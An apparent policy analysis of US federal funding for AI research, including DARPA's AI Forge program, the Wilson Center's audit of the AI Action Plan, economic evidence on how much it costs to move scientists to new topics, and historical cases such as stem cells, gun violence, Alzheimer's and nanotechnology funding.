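In late August 2026 the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The lack of projects and outcomes was to be expected, because the first call had only just closed, and pitches, final selection and contract negotiations take time.

The lack of announcements since then is a little more informative, because universities usually publicize this kind of money. DARPA's program page still mentioned no awards in late October, and neither the agencies nor the universities appear to have announced any by the end of November. When a team from the University of Maryland and New York University won $1.8 million from DARPA to develop benchmarks for the robustness of language models, Maryland announced it in an article titled *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Some AI Forge winners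 may already know they were selected and be negotiating their subcontracts, but there is no public evidence that AI Forge has paid for any university research.

Future awards may be hard to trace because the universities will be subcontractors of Riverside Research. A search for grants that NSF or DARPA made directly to universities could miss these awards. Counting the projects will require looking for subcontracts or relying on what the forum publishes.

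The program is now in its second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's home page, listed nine challenges in late November in place of the original fifteen. The program has also added a fourth heading, "AI assurance", which covers verifying difficult AI results and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

Some of the problems under the new assurance heading are similar to ones the first list filed elsewhere. Under interpretability, that list had a challenge on checking the results of AI systems that do science, and under control, it had one on predicting whether an AI agent will perform as intended. Counts of projects by heading therefore won't be comparable between the two cycles.

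The same page gives CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. As of November 25, it also still listed October 23 as the release date for the next cycle's schedule. GovSignals had said it would post the schedule on the members' portal, and may well have done so without anyone updating the public page.

DARPA revises the challenges every six months to keep up with the technology. This makes sense for AI research, where a problem that looks hard in January may be solved by December, but it makes entry harder for newcomers. A rejected idea can be resubmitted only if it fits the new list. A professor who spends a year preparing to enter the field will see the list change twice, while an established group can adjust its proposal in a few days.

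If the first subcontracts begin around the end of 2026, the first projects will finish around the end of 2027. Some papers could appear earlier, because machine learning researchers often post results before a project ends.

### Other calls since July 2025

Besides AI Forge, DARPA's CLARA program (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) also funds work related to these subjects. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can follow and check how an AI system reached a conclusion. This is close to the "interpretable models" strategy of the old Explainable AI program. The approach would be less useful for understanding the large models that companies already sell.

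NSF's initiatives linked to the Action Plan are mostly about using AI. The agency gave testbed grants to Rutgers, Cornell, the University of Maryland and the University of Michigan for work in wireless communication, transportation, disaster planning and agriculture. ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, described the grants as in line with the plan. Testing AI under realistic conditions can reveal that it is unreliable, so these grants are somewhat relevant to robustness. But they fall under the plan's section on evaluation, and a professor of agricultural engineering can win one without studying how a model works internally.

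When the White House published the plan, NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, promised new AI Research Institutes "over the coming weeks". *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* presented them as part of a series of initiatives aligned with the plan. As with TRAILS in 2023, the competitions for these institutes must have been nearly over by then.

The largest item is a $400 million network of automated laboratories that scientists can program remotely. NSF is contributing $380 million, according to the Wilson Center. The Action Plan's science section recommended such laboratories. NSF's share would pay for about 250 AI Forge projects at the first-cycle cap, excluding computing. The comparison is rough, since laboratories need buildings and robots and the network will presumably run for years. Still, DARPA spoke in June of "several" AI Forge awards a year, so among the plan's research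 recommendations, AI for science has received the larger sums.

### An audit of all 103 recommendations

The Wilson Center, a policy research institute in Washington, checked every recommendation in the Action Plan against the public record as of August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

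A recommendation counts as "completed" here if an agency finished a public administrative output, such as a guideline or a procurement tool, whether or not that output achieved its purpose. Agencies may also have acted on recommendations labeled "not publicly verifiable", particularly those on defense and intelligence, where the work may be secret.

The Wilson Center found the most progress where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. It found less where the work depends on construction, appropriations, companies, foreign governments or long cooperation between agencies. Most of the evidence it found was guidance, requests for information, solicitations, program announcements and similar documents.

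AI Forge fits this pattern so far. Its public output is a report, a request for information, a website, a call for proposals and a revised list of challenges. All of these are necessary, and DARPA produced them quickly, but a university laboratory can't use them to hire anyone. Under the same pattern, the hackathon would likely be slow because it needs five federal bodies to coordinate. The Wilson Center doesn't mention a hackathon.

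The strategic plan is a document that OSTP is in charge of, and it needs no construction and very little money, so it should have been among the easiest recommendations to complete. If it is still unpublished, the most likely explanation is that nobody in the White House needs it much. Agencies already know what to favor from the Action Plan, the budget memos and the national security strategy of August 2026, and DARPA has shown that it can start a program without the strategic plan.

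The Wilson Center wants Congress to require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations, covering results as well as whether programs exist. For AI Forge, a useful entry would list the number of abstracts, the winning teams and the subjects each principal investigator had published on in the previous five years. The publication subjects would show whether the money was reaching newcomers or researchers already in the field, and DARPA could compile them from the résumés that applicants already have to submit.

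## How much does it cost to move scientists to a new topic?

The best estimate comes from biomedicine, where persuading a scientist to take up a slightly different topic takes about four times the usual expected grant money. Machine learning researchers probably switch more easily, but they also publish fewer papers when they do. If AI Forge doesn't pay enough to cover the cost of switching, it will mostly fund people who don't have to switch.

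### How far is a call from a scientist's past work?

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how far scientists will change direction for money. NIH accepts proposals on almost any health topic. It also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. A typical request offers $2 million to $3 million, according to Myers's 2019 summary, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*.

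Myers matched potential applicants with requests to form 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs, so the estimates are based on roughly 11,000 applications.

For each pair, Myers needed to know how close the request was to the scientist's earlier publications. The measure came from the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the government's database of biomedical papers. It scores two documents, *a* and *b*, by the topics they share:

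$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x}=\lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{1/f_j}$$

Here *w* is the weight of topic *j* in a document. It rises with λ, which depends on how often the topic comes up in that document, and falls with *f*, how common the topic is in general. A shared mention of cells adds little to two documents' similarity score. If both discuss a protein that comes up a thousand times less often than cells, that match adds a thousand times as much, other things being equal.

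Myers illustrates the scale with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Judging by NIH applications, this scientist's average next project would be something like a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer to the old one would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. Most people outside virology would call these two possible next projects the same line of work, but the gap between them is the "small" move whose cost Myers estimates.

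### The price of a small move

In Myers's model, a scientist compares the money on offer with the cost of going after it. The payoff *V* from answering a request rises with the purse *p* (the total money available) and with the similarity *s* between the request and the scientist's past work. It falls with the number of rivals the scientist expects. To keep the payoff constant when similarity drops, the purse has to grow:

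$$\Delta p = -\,\frac{\partial V/\partial s}{\partial V/\partial p}\;\Delta s$$

The fraction is how much it costs to move scientists a given distance from their current topic. Its inverse is the elasticity in Myers's title, or how far scientists change direction for a given amount of money.

By the published estimate, expected NIH funding must be four times as large to move a scientist one standard deviation of distance to a new topic. Expected funding is the size of the award times the chance of winning it. Suppose the virologist has a one in four chance of winning $400,000 a year for the dengue trial, so the expected funding is $100,000 a year. An award of $400,000 is close to the first-year average in one of Myers's samples. For the project on simian immunodeficiency virus to be equally attractive, its expected funding would have to be $400,000 a year. NIH could guarantee a grant of that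 size, or it could keep the odds at one in four and offer $1.6 million a year.

Myers estimated the fraction by comparing how the same scientist responded to different requests, which removes differences in how often people apply overall. To estimate the competition each scientist expected, Myers predicted everyone's chance of applying from the purse, the request's other features and each person's similarity to the request, then added up everyone else's chances. The actual number of applicants would be a poor substitute, because some requests attract more applicants for reasons that the data don't capture.

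The estimate is valid only if one scientist's closeness to a topic affects other scientists' decisions solely by making that person a more likely competitor. If scientists who work on similar topics also persuade each other to apply, the estimate is wrong. Myers asked some past applicants and heard nothing to suggest that this happens.

The fourfold figure is quite uncertain. Myers reran the model with several definitions of similarity. In the four versions that account for competition and measure both variables in standard deviations, the effect of similarity is between 3.2 and 5.6 times the effect of money. Without the adjustment for competition, the ratio is between 5.0 and 8.9, because larger sums attract more competitors, which makes the effect of money look smaller than it is. Similarity matters far more than money in all of these versions.

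A bigger worry is that NIH didn't randomly set how much money each request offered. NIH staff told Myers that they often use requests to fund topics on which the agency has no active grants. Scientists probably like those topics less. If NIH also offered the most money for the least popular topics, money would seem to attract scientists less than it does, and the estimated cost of moving them to a new topic would be too high. Requests from Congress might bias the estimate the other way, since they tend to favor diseases where the science is promising.

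*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a request has roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether scientists respond as being at the 80th percentile. Someone at the 80th percentile is closer to the topic than four fifths of potential applicants and still hardly responds. A call on interpretability could therefore attract many interpretability researchers and almost nobody from neighboring fields.

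Award sizes are also evidence of this cost. NIH's targeted grants paid about 9 percent more in their first year than ordinary grants in the same research area and year, and 22 percent more when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. If moving cost nothing, scientists would compete for the better-paying grants until the advantage disappeared. These premiums are much smaller than fourfold, probably because most people who answer a request haven't moved far.

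### Three versions of the estimate

Myers has published the result in three forms, and they look inconsistent at first.

| Version | Size of the move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | One standard deviation | Four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year |
| 2019 summary | 30 percent | Roughly $4 million |
| 2020 paper | One standard deviation | Four times the expected funding |

The abstract of the draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, gives a yearly amount, while the 2019 summary gives $4 million for the whole grant. An article about the draft by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) connects the two. It describes a switch from one virus to another in the same research animal as a move to a field "30% less" similar, at a cost of $1 million a year, and says that these grants typically last four years, which makes $4 million in total.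 The summary doesn't say that the $4 million is extra money, but the figures agree only if it is.

The published abstract gives no dollar figure and describes the funding needed for a small change of direction only as "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The multiple of four is in the paper's appendix. For AI, the multiple is more useful than the dollar amounts, because those come from NIH grants of the 2000s.

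Myers's view of targeted funding also changed. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked "quite similar", but by 2020 Myers thought the benefits might be larger.

### What NIH got for its money

Myers measured the effect of the targeted grants by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers (16 to 24 percent more, according to ACSH's account of the draft), and their papers were closer to the topic of the request.

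So targeted money does lead to some research on the chosen topic that would not otherwise have happened. But both effects faded after four to five years, about as long as the grants lasted, and the scientists mostly went back to their earlier work. Myers concluded that a lasting change might take much larger sums.

Targeted research costs more because NIH has to pay people to move, but Myers reports in the published paper that this added cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The raw averages fit this. Before the funding decision, applicants to requests and applicants for ordinary grants had each published about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterward, applicants to requests averaged 10.3 such papers and the others 9.0. The quality of the work was about the same, at least as measured by the journals it appeared in. With all of Myers's controls,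 winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of a scientist's journals by about 7 percent.

This is good news for an agency that wants more papers per dollar, but less clearly so for additionality. A productive scientist who answers a call on interpretability would presumably have been productive on another subject, so another field loses part of what the program gains. That loss is worth accepting if the White House is right that interpretability deserves priority.

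### Calls with money and calls without

NIH also issues program announcements, which describe research it would like to see but usually reserve no money for it. Myers excluded these announcements, except for one variant that reserves money and works just like a request. The fourfold estimate therefore applies only to calls with money set aside.

The formula suggests that a call with no extra funding appeals only to scientists who wouldn't have to move, because it offers nothing to make up for a loss of similarity. The exception is a scientist who thinks the call greatly improves the chance of winning an ordinary grant. For the virologist to move, that chance would have to rise from one in four to certainty.

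A White House priority document is much more like a program announcement than a request for applications. It is arguably weaker, because a program announcement comes from the agency that will judge the proposals. The AI Action Plan had nothing like a request for applications until DARPA funded AI Forge. The line about interpretability in the September 2025 budget memo never had its own funding, so any professors who responded to it were probably already working on interpretability, or on something they could describe that way.

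Congress has long given NIH similar hints. In its appropriations bills, it regularly asks for research on particular diseases without earmarking money, and those diseases often appear later in NIH's requests. NIH staff told Myers that congressional offices often follow up with phone calls and visits, which fits MITRE's point about pressure during budget season.

The hints become less specific by the time they reach a funding call, though. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus. The request for applications that covered a Zika vaccine was called "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", and scientists could answer it with work on many other viruses or drug-resistant bacteria. Similarly, a call about trustworthy AI could easily let scientists work on many topics other than control.

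Myers quotes Thomas Insel, then head of the National Institute of Mental Health, on why an agency would issue requests. They can support risky work that might do badly in ordinary peer review, open up neglected fields, and build programs that nobody would propose unprompted. AI control research could benefit from all three.

NIH published 756 funding announcements in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to March 15, according to *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (formernih, 2026), an essay by a former program official. The counts may include announcements with no money attached, so they don't show exactly how much targeted funding has disappeared. But the government can't use funding announcements to steer scientists if its largest funder of biomedical research stops issuing them.

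### The pivot penalty

Funding doesn't guarantee that a scientist's move to a new topic will succeed. Hill, Yin and colleagues examined 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million US patents, and found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact the new work has (*The Pivot Penalty in Research*, *Nature*, 2025).

A paper's pivot score measures how far its author has moved from earlier work. It compares the mix of journals the paper cites with the mix cited in the same author's papers over the previous three years. A score of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and a score of 1 means they have no journals in common. Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 had scores of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95.

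Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were high-impact, meaning among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots. The penalty for pivoting has grown over the past five decades, and it also affects researchers with grants.

Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when outside events pushed or pulled scientists into new topics, such as the retraction of a paper they had built on. This suggests that the penalty isn't just a result of researchers changing topics when their careers are going badly.

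The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to a national research priority. The need was obvious, funders and journals were eager for the work, and researchers from all over science joined in. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 COVID-19 papers from 2020, which attracted more citations than other work. But among the researchers who wrote them, those who had moved furthest from their earlier work still had less impact than those who had moved a short way.

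A professor who expects this penalty will want the grant to make up for a likely loss of reputation as well as the time spent learning, which may be one reason Myers's price is so high.

Citations are an imperfect measure here. A newcomer's paper may go uncited because it is poor, or because established researchers don't know the author. A mediocre first paper on AI control could be worth having if the student who wrote it stays in the field. But an agency that judges a program by its most influential papers will get better results by funding people who already work on the topic, which doesn't enlarge the field.

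### Does the length of a grant matter?

AI Forge offers up to $1.5 million for twelve months, which is unusually large for such a short grant. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) looked at 222,041 grants to large US research universities and found that bigger grants usually last longer. The median grant at these universities is $300,000 over three years.

Myers and Tham asked a nationally representative sample of professors to imagine receiving a grant. They randomized the grant's amount and duration and let the professors choose how it would change their research. The options were to take on riskier projects, work faster, pursue topics less related to their current work, expand ongoing projects, or make their results more accurate.

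Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, but they reduced the emphasis on speed for all professors. Professors were more likely to expand their existing work with larger grants and to explore with smaller ones. A large, short award like AI Forge's should therefore encourage fast work on familiar subjects, whereas newcomers to AI control generally need time to explore an unfamiliar one.

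But a realistic change in a grant's size or length, of about 15 to 30 percent, moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Shortening a grant from three years to one is a much bigger change, so its effect could be larger. The imaginary grant could also fund any project the professor liked, so the survey provides little evidence about grants tied to a topic.

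In a second experiment, Myers and Tham estimated what an extra year is worth to professors. They assumed that the value of a grant depends on its amount *A* and duration *D* as follows:

$$v = \alpha\,A^{\gamma}D^{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.8$$

The average professor would give up about $50,000 to have a grant last one more year. A 1 percent increase in a grant's money is worth nearly four times as much to them as a 1 percent increase in its length. At that ratio, a professor would accept about $1.26 million over two years in place of AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million over one. If the ratio holds for grants this unusual, DARPA could save almost $240,000 per project without making the award less attractive, but it would get its results a year later.

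Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners work. Professors care most about a grant's size, relative to its length, if their research needs a lot of capital, they can easily find other funding, or they are comfortable with risk. One-year awards will therefore probably appeal most to laboratories that already have other grants.

### Do machine learning researchers switch more easily?

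The NIH estimates probably overstate the cost in AI. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory routinely costs more than $100,000, as Myers points out, and may be useless for a different kind of experiment. A computer vision researcher who takes up interpretability can use the same computers and much of the same code, and attend the same conferences. AI projects are often shorter as well. Expertise, a network of colleagues and the reputation that comes from years on one subject don't carry over so easily, and Myers's estimate includes the cost of those too.

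Nobody appears to have estimated Myers's price for computer scientists. The closest evidence comes from *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025), which studied how machine learning researchers reacted to deep learning after the 2012 ImageNet contest. It tracked 5,359 people through 2022, all of whom had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the decade before the contest. For each year, it scored how similar a researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. The average was 41, which Bao and colleagues consider low. Machine learning researchers seem to change topics a lot, even without a special grant for it.

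Changing topics still reduced output. After 2013, researchers whose new work was 10 points less similar to their old work published about 0.28 fewer papers a year at the two conferences. But those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points higher in citations, the reverse of what Hill and colleagues found.

The two results can both be right. Everyone in the study by Bao and colleagues had already published at a leading machine learning conference, and the outcomes counted only papers at those conferences. Switching from older statistical methods to neural networks is a large change by that community's standards, but a small one compared with an economist starting to write about viruses. The whole field was also moving toward neural networks. Work on the old methods lost its audience, so continuing with them became riskier than switching for anyone who cared about citations.

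The deep learning example overstates the citations a researcher can expect from moving to interpretability, and overstates them even more for AI control. Interpretability has an audience at the leading conferences, so a researcher who takes it up may gain a similar advantage. AI control has had only a handful of papers there, and a newcomer might wait years to be cited. Even in deep learning, the citation advantage for researchers who moved was close to zero until 2015 and then grew through 2022, so a twelve-month project would end long before a similar benefit appeared.

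Bao and colleagues also found that the most prolific researchers changed the least, as did those in large, long-standing teams. They had the most output to lose. If the same holds for AI Forge, the program will have the hardest time moving the people a university would be proudest to nominate.

These are associations, and Bao and colleagues don't claim that they are causal. When they matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent one in each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was no longer statistically significant. The number of researchers with enough papers to be scored also fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, and those who stopped publishing at the two conferences were mostly junior or less productive. Some may have tried to switch topics and failed, and others may have moved to the new deep learning conference, ICLR. Adding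 ICLR papers didn't change the main results.

The same amount of funding would therefore probably move more machine learning researchers than biologists, though nobody knows how many more. Researchers in both fields seem to lose output when they switch topics, and the loss matters most to those about to come up for tenure.

Scientists may find it easier to move to a new topic if they work with someone who already knows it. After 2013, the machine learning researchers who kept publishing took on more new coauthors. But the penalty in *Nature*'s pivot study persisted across different kinds of collaboration, which gives less reason for hope.

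*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found similar evidence among applicants to doctoral programs. Those who change fields are about 5 percent less likely to get in than comparable applicants who don't. For the average switcher, that is a drop of 0.8 percentage points from an acceptance rate of 15 percent. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove most of the penalty, but this result was statistically significant only under two alternative measures of the distance between fields. A professor of AI control could write such a letter for a physics student without DARPA spending anything.

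## What happened when government funding pushed or withdrew from other fields?

When the federal government restricted funding for stem cell research, US output fell quickly, then recovered within about six years. Gun violence research, which had few other funders, stayed small for two decades. When the government increased funding for Alzheimer's disease and nanotechnology, new researchers entered those fields, but researchers also relabeled a good deal of existing work.

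Economists have done little research on what happens to a field when the government pushes or withdraws funding. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH funding, lists large targeted programs such as the War on Cancer among the neglected topics. The evidence is strongest for stem cells and weakest for nanotechnology.

### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998. It used money from the company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. In August 2000 NIH said it would fund work on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing and share. The Bush administration froze that process, and in August 2001 it announced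 that federal money could pay for research on lines that already existed but not on new ones. States, companies and donors could still fund work on new lines.

NIH had never awarded money for this research before, so the policy was a restriction only compared with what scientists had expected.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, took 16 founding papers from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, separately for authors in the United States and elsewhere. The US share of science was shrinking anyway, so they needed a comparison. They chose RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. It was also a US breakthrough of 1998, and no policy had restricted it. Leaving out their adjustments for the year and for each paper's age, the calculation amounts to this:

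$$\text{effect}=\frac{R^{\text{stem}}_{\text{after}}\,/\,R^{\text{stem}}_{\text{before}}}{R^{\text{RNAi}}_{\text{after}}\,/\,R^{\text{RNAi}}_{\text{before}}}-1$$

Here *R* is the number of citing papers from the US divided by the number from other countries. If *R* fell by half for stem cells and stayed the same for RNAi, the effect would be minus 50 percent.

US output was about 51 percent below the predicted level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the last year of data, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

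Output at the 25 leading US universities returned almost to the predicted level after 2003, while other US institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that US scientists wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State money came too late to start the rebound, since the first state to fund projects, New Jersey, did so in December 2005.

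Working around the limits on federal stem cell funding was expensive. Scientists who used new cell lines had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded work, often in a second laboratory. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told a reporter "I'm limiting my effort in this field", according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. But The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy had increased total funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists to fund the research themselves. Both could be true, since a well-connected university could raise money that a smaller one couldn't.

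The estimate has two weaknesses. First, a policy announced in August 2001 can hardly have halved that year's papers. Furman and colleagues attribute this early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. Second, they concede that the same uncertainty may explain some of the later decline. If they are right about the early drop, scientists responded to a signal before any rule changed.

The other weakness is the choice of comparison field. When they compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNAi, the US shortfall stood out only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because laboratories could easily switch from embryonic cells to the other kinds. But switching would have raised US output in the comparison field and made the gap look larger. The US may have been losing ground in stem cell research generally, for reasons largely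 unrelated to embryos.

### Gun violence research after 1996 and after 2020

In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from using its money to advocate or promote gun control but did not forbid research. Congress also took $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on firearm injury research the year before, and assigned it to brain injuries. Giffords, a gun control advocacy group, says in *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding* that federal gun research "virtually froze".

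The Trace (2024), a news site about gun violence, reported that federal spending on gun research stayed low, averaging less than $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015. Most of the studies funded before 2020 were about broader problems, such as suicide or alcoholism, and included guns only incidentally.

Funding for gun violence research is usually compared with funding for other leading causes of death. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *U.S. significantly boosts funding for gun violence research* summarizes a 2017 analysis, which estimated that gun violence would have received roughly $100 million a year if it had been funded in proportion to those causes. This comparison measures neglect well, but it is a poor measure of what Congress did in 1996. Congress removed $2.6 million, so most of the $100 million gap already existed or came from later decisions not to expand the field.

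Researchers made some of those decisions. In Axios' *Gun injury research gains steam* (2021), Emmy Betz, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Colorado, recalled mentors advising against the subject early in her career. A student who takes such advice never applies for a grant to study it, so a count of rejected proposals would not include that student.

In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC could study gun violence, and from 2020 it gave the CDC and NIH a combined $25 million a year for this research. The two agencies awarded about $149.5 million from 2020 to 2022, according to Medical Xpress (2024). That is about twice the $75 million Congress reserved for those three years. Either the agencies added money from their general budgets, or the total includes broader studies that only touch on guns.

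Publications on gun violence rose by 86 percent between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, and registered clinical trials rose by 90 percent. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* reported that federal funding caused the increase, but the study behind these figures, published in *JAMA Surgery*, found only an association. The study compared the two periods without a comparison field, such as RNAi, to show what would have happened anyway. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which gave researchers another reason to study them. Few papers published in 2020 or 2021 could have come from grants that began in 2020.

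Of the gun violence publications in the study, which go back to 1985, 47 percent had no funding. NIH funded 16 percent and the CDC 11 percent. A researcher with a salary and access to hospital records can write a paper on gun injuries without a grant, so the government's approval may have mattered as much as its money. Megan Ranney, one of the researchers, called federal funding "a motivator and legitimator". Betz told Axios that the money was bringing junior researchers into the field, though neither Betz nor Ranney said how many.

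Funding then leveled off. The Trace reported that by late 2024 Congress had not acted on a White House proposal to give the CDC another $22.5 million.

### Alzheimer's money and the people who won it

Congress tripled NIH's annual budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias within three years, to $1.9 billion in 2018, according to Science (2018). Most of the money went through the National Institute on Aging, whose total budget grew from $1.2 billion in 2015 to $3.1 billion in 2019, according to the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center.

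The institute wanted new researchers as well as bigger laboratories. Its director, Richard Hodes, told the Senate that 452 investigators had won new dementia grants from 2015 to 2017. For 27 percent of them, it was their first independent NIH grant. Another 36 percent were established researchers who had never had NIH money for Alzheimer's, so 63 percent in total were newcomers.

The true share of newcomers to the subject was lower. Some of the established researchers had already studied Alzheimer's with foundation money, and a scientist who wins a first grant may have trained in an Alzheimer's laboratory. Among 695 winners of NIH's standard research grant from 2015 to 2018, only 38 percent were new to dementia research. About three fifths of those newcomers were established in another field, which is still a sizable 22 percent of all winners. But without the same figures for the years before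 the surge, we can't tell how many of these researchers the money attracted.

Darren Baker of the Mayo Clinic is an example of a researcher who actually took up new work as funding shifted. Baker had studied cancer and aging, particularly senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but don't die. With cancer grants scarce and Alzheimer's funding growing, Baker gave a drug that kills senescent cells to mice with an Alzheimer's-like illness. The mice lost less memory than expected, and the data helped Baker win a grant from the National Institute on Aging in 2017. Baker still used the old expertise, but the cancer work would not have required this experiment.

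Other moves were more superficial. "Nearly everyone I know is putting the words 'Alzheimer's disease' in their grants", Matt Kaeberlein, who studies aging at the University of Washington, told Science. Researchers had a strong incentive to do this, because in 2018 the institute funded most Alzheimer's proposals that reviewers ranked in the top 28 percent, but only the top 19 percent of other proposals.

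Alzheimer's research did broaden beyond the dominant theory, which blamed two proteins, amyloid and tau. Work on other possible causes grew from less than half of NIH's Alzheimer's portfolio to about 70 percent of its basic research within a few years, according to the institute's head of neuroscience. But some scientists complained that academic reviewers still rejected new ideas that the institute's staff had asked for.

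This push has also lasted. Congress renewed the Alzheimer's earmark every year from fiscal year 2016, and the Alzheimer's Association (2026), an advocacy group, put annual NIH funding for Alzheimer's above $3.8 billion in February 2026. But the number of new grants fell from 369 in 2024 to 177 in 2025, according to The Week's *DEI clashes lead to funding cuts for Alzheimer's research*.

The surge may not have been a good use of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Curing Alzheimer's by Investing in Aging Research* calls the earmark "a failed experiment" because research on aging in general had made more progress. A program can draw scientists into a field even when their work would be more useful elsewhere.

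### Nanotechnology under a new name

The National Nanotechnology Initiative is the closest of these cases to the federal AI plans. President Clinton announced it in January 2000, and it began in fiscal year 2001. It has no research budget of its own. Agencies fund nanotechnology from their own appropriations and report the amounts, and the White House publishes the total, much as it does for AI.

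The initiative's definition of nanotechnology covers work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometers in size, where materials can have unusual properties. Many scientists were already working at that scale. Chemists had made catalysts from tiny metal particles for decades, and physicists at IBM had spelled out the company's name with 35 atoms in 1989. In 2001, these scientists could start calling their work nanotechnology without changing their experiments.

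Reported spending and publications both grew quickly after that, but no accepted figure exists for how much of the growth was existing work under a new label. Comparing the US with other countries doesn't help much, because dozens of governments soon launched their own programs. Some of the growth was certainly real, since the Department of Energy built five new research centers with shared instruments.

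In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 119 projects in the initiative that agencies had reported as mainly about the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology. It found that 22 of them, or 18 percent, were not. Many of the 22 were instead about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

That figure can't be applied to nanotechnology as a whole, which is defined more loosely and could have a higher share. It also measures how agencies classified projects, not how professors described them. Agencies could misclassify AI control projects just as easily, because federal documents use "control" loosely.

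### What scientists change and what they protect

Scientists have more options than obeying a funder or ignoring it. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorts their responses into four types, and the cases above supply an example of most of them:

- Scientists can change the funding available to them. Harvard did this when it raised private money for stem cells.
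- They can change how they get money, for instance by approaching another funder or describing the same work differently. Relabeling belongs here.
- They can change how they use money, such as by spending part of one grant on another project.
- They can change the content of their research, as Baker did.

Only the last of these directly redirects research, but they can look alike from outside. For example, a laboratory that wins an Alzheimer's grant might be doing any of the last three.

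Complaints that researchers spend grants on something other than the approved project are old. Sampat recounts that in 1962 a congressional investigation objected that NIH grantees had "unlimited freedom to change an approved research project". Four years earlier, an official review had defended NIH's disease-based institutes by saying that a scientist did not have to "angle" or "slant" research to get money from them, so people were evidently already worried about scientists relabeling their work to win funding.

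Laudel (2006) interviewed physicists at Australian and German universities for *The art of getting funded* and found that dependence on outside grants affected the content and quality of their work. The physicists adapted differently depending on their country's funding conditions and on whether they were top scientists. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compared biomedical researchers in privately funded centers at one Danish university with colleagues in an ordinary department that the changes in funding had hurt. It found that researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their work as money became concentrated on fewer specialties.

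Scientists protect their line of research if they have the resources to do so. The stem cell researchers kept their question and changed their funders, laboratories and collaborators. Furman and colleagues also describe geneticists who resisted when DuPont enforced its patents on mice bred to develop cancer, with the best-resourced scientists resisting the most.

Scientists have reason to understate a funder's influence on their work when a sociologist interviews them about academic freedom, and to overstate how much their work has changed when they write a grant proposal. An evaluator who relied on only one of these accounts could badly misjudge the size of the effect.

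### Telling a new project from a new description

In one of its calls for Alzheimer's research in the behavioral and social sciences, the National Institute on Aging tried to prevent applicants from relabeling existing work. Applicants could build on their earlier work, but the project could not be "a minor extension or scale-up" of it. Winners had to devote at least 35 percent of their research effort to the project. The institute did not ask for preliminary data, which removed one advantage of people who had been studying the disease for years.

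Another call, the National Institute on Aging's *Small Research Grant Program for the Next Generation of Researchers in AD/ADRD*, defined newcomers by their record. Applicants needed expertise in their own field but could not have held a major dementia award. NIH (2019) took a third approach, inviting established researchers from other fields to run pilot studies so that they could try the subject before committing to it.

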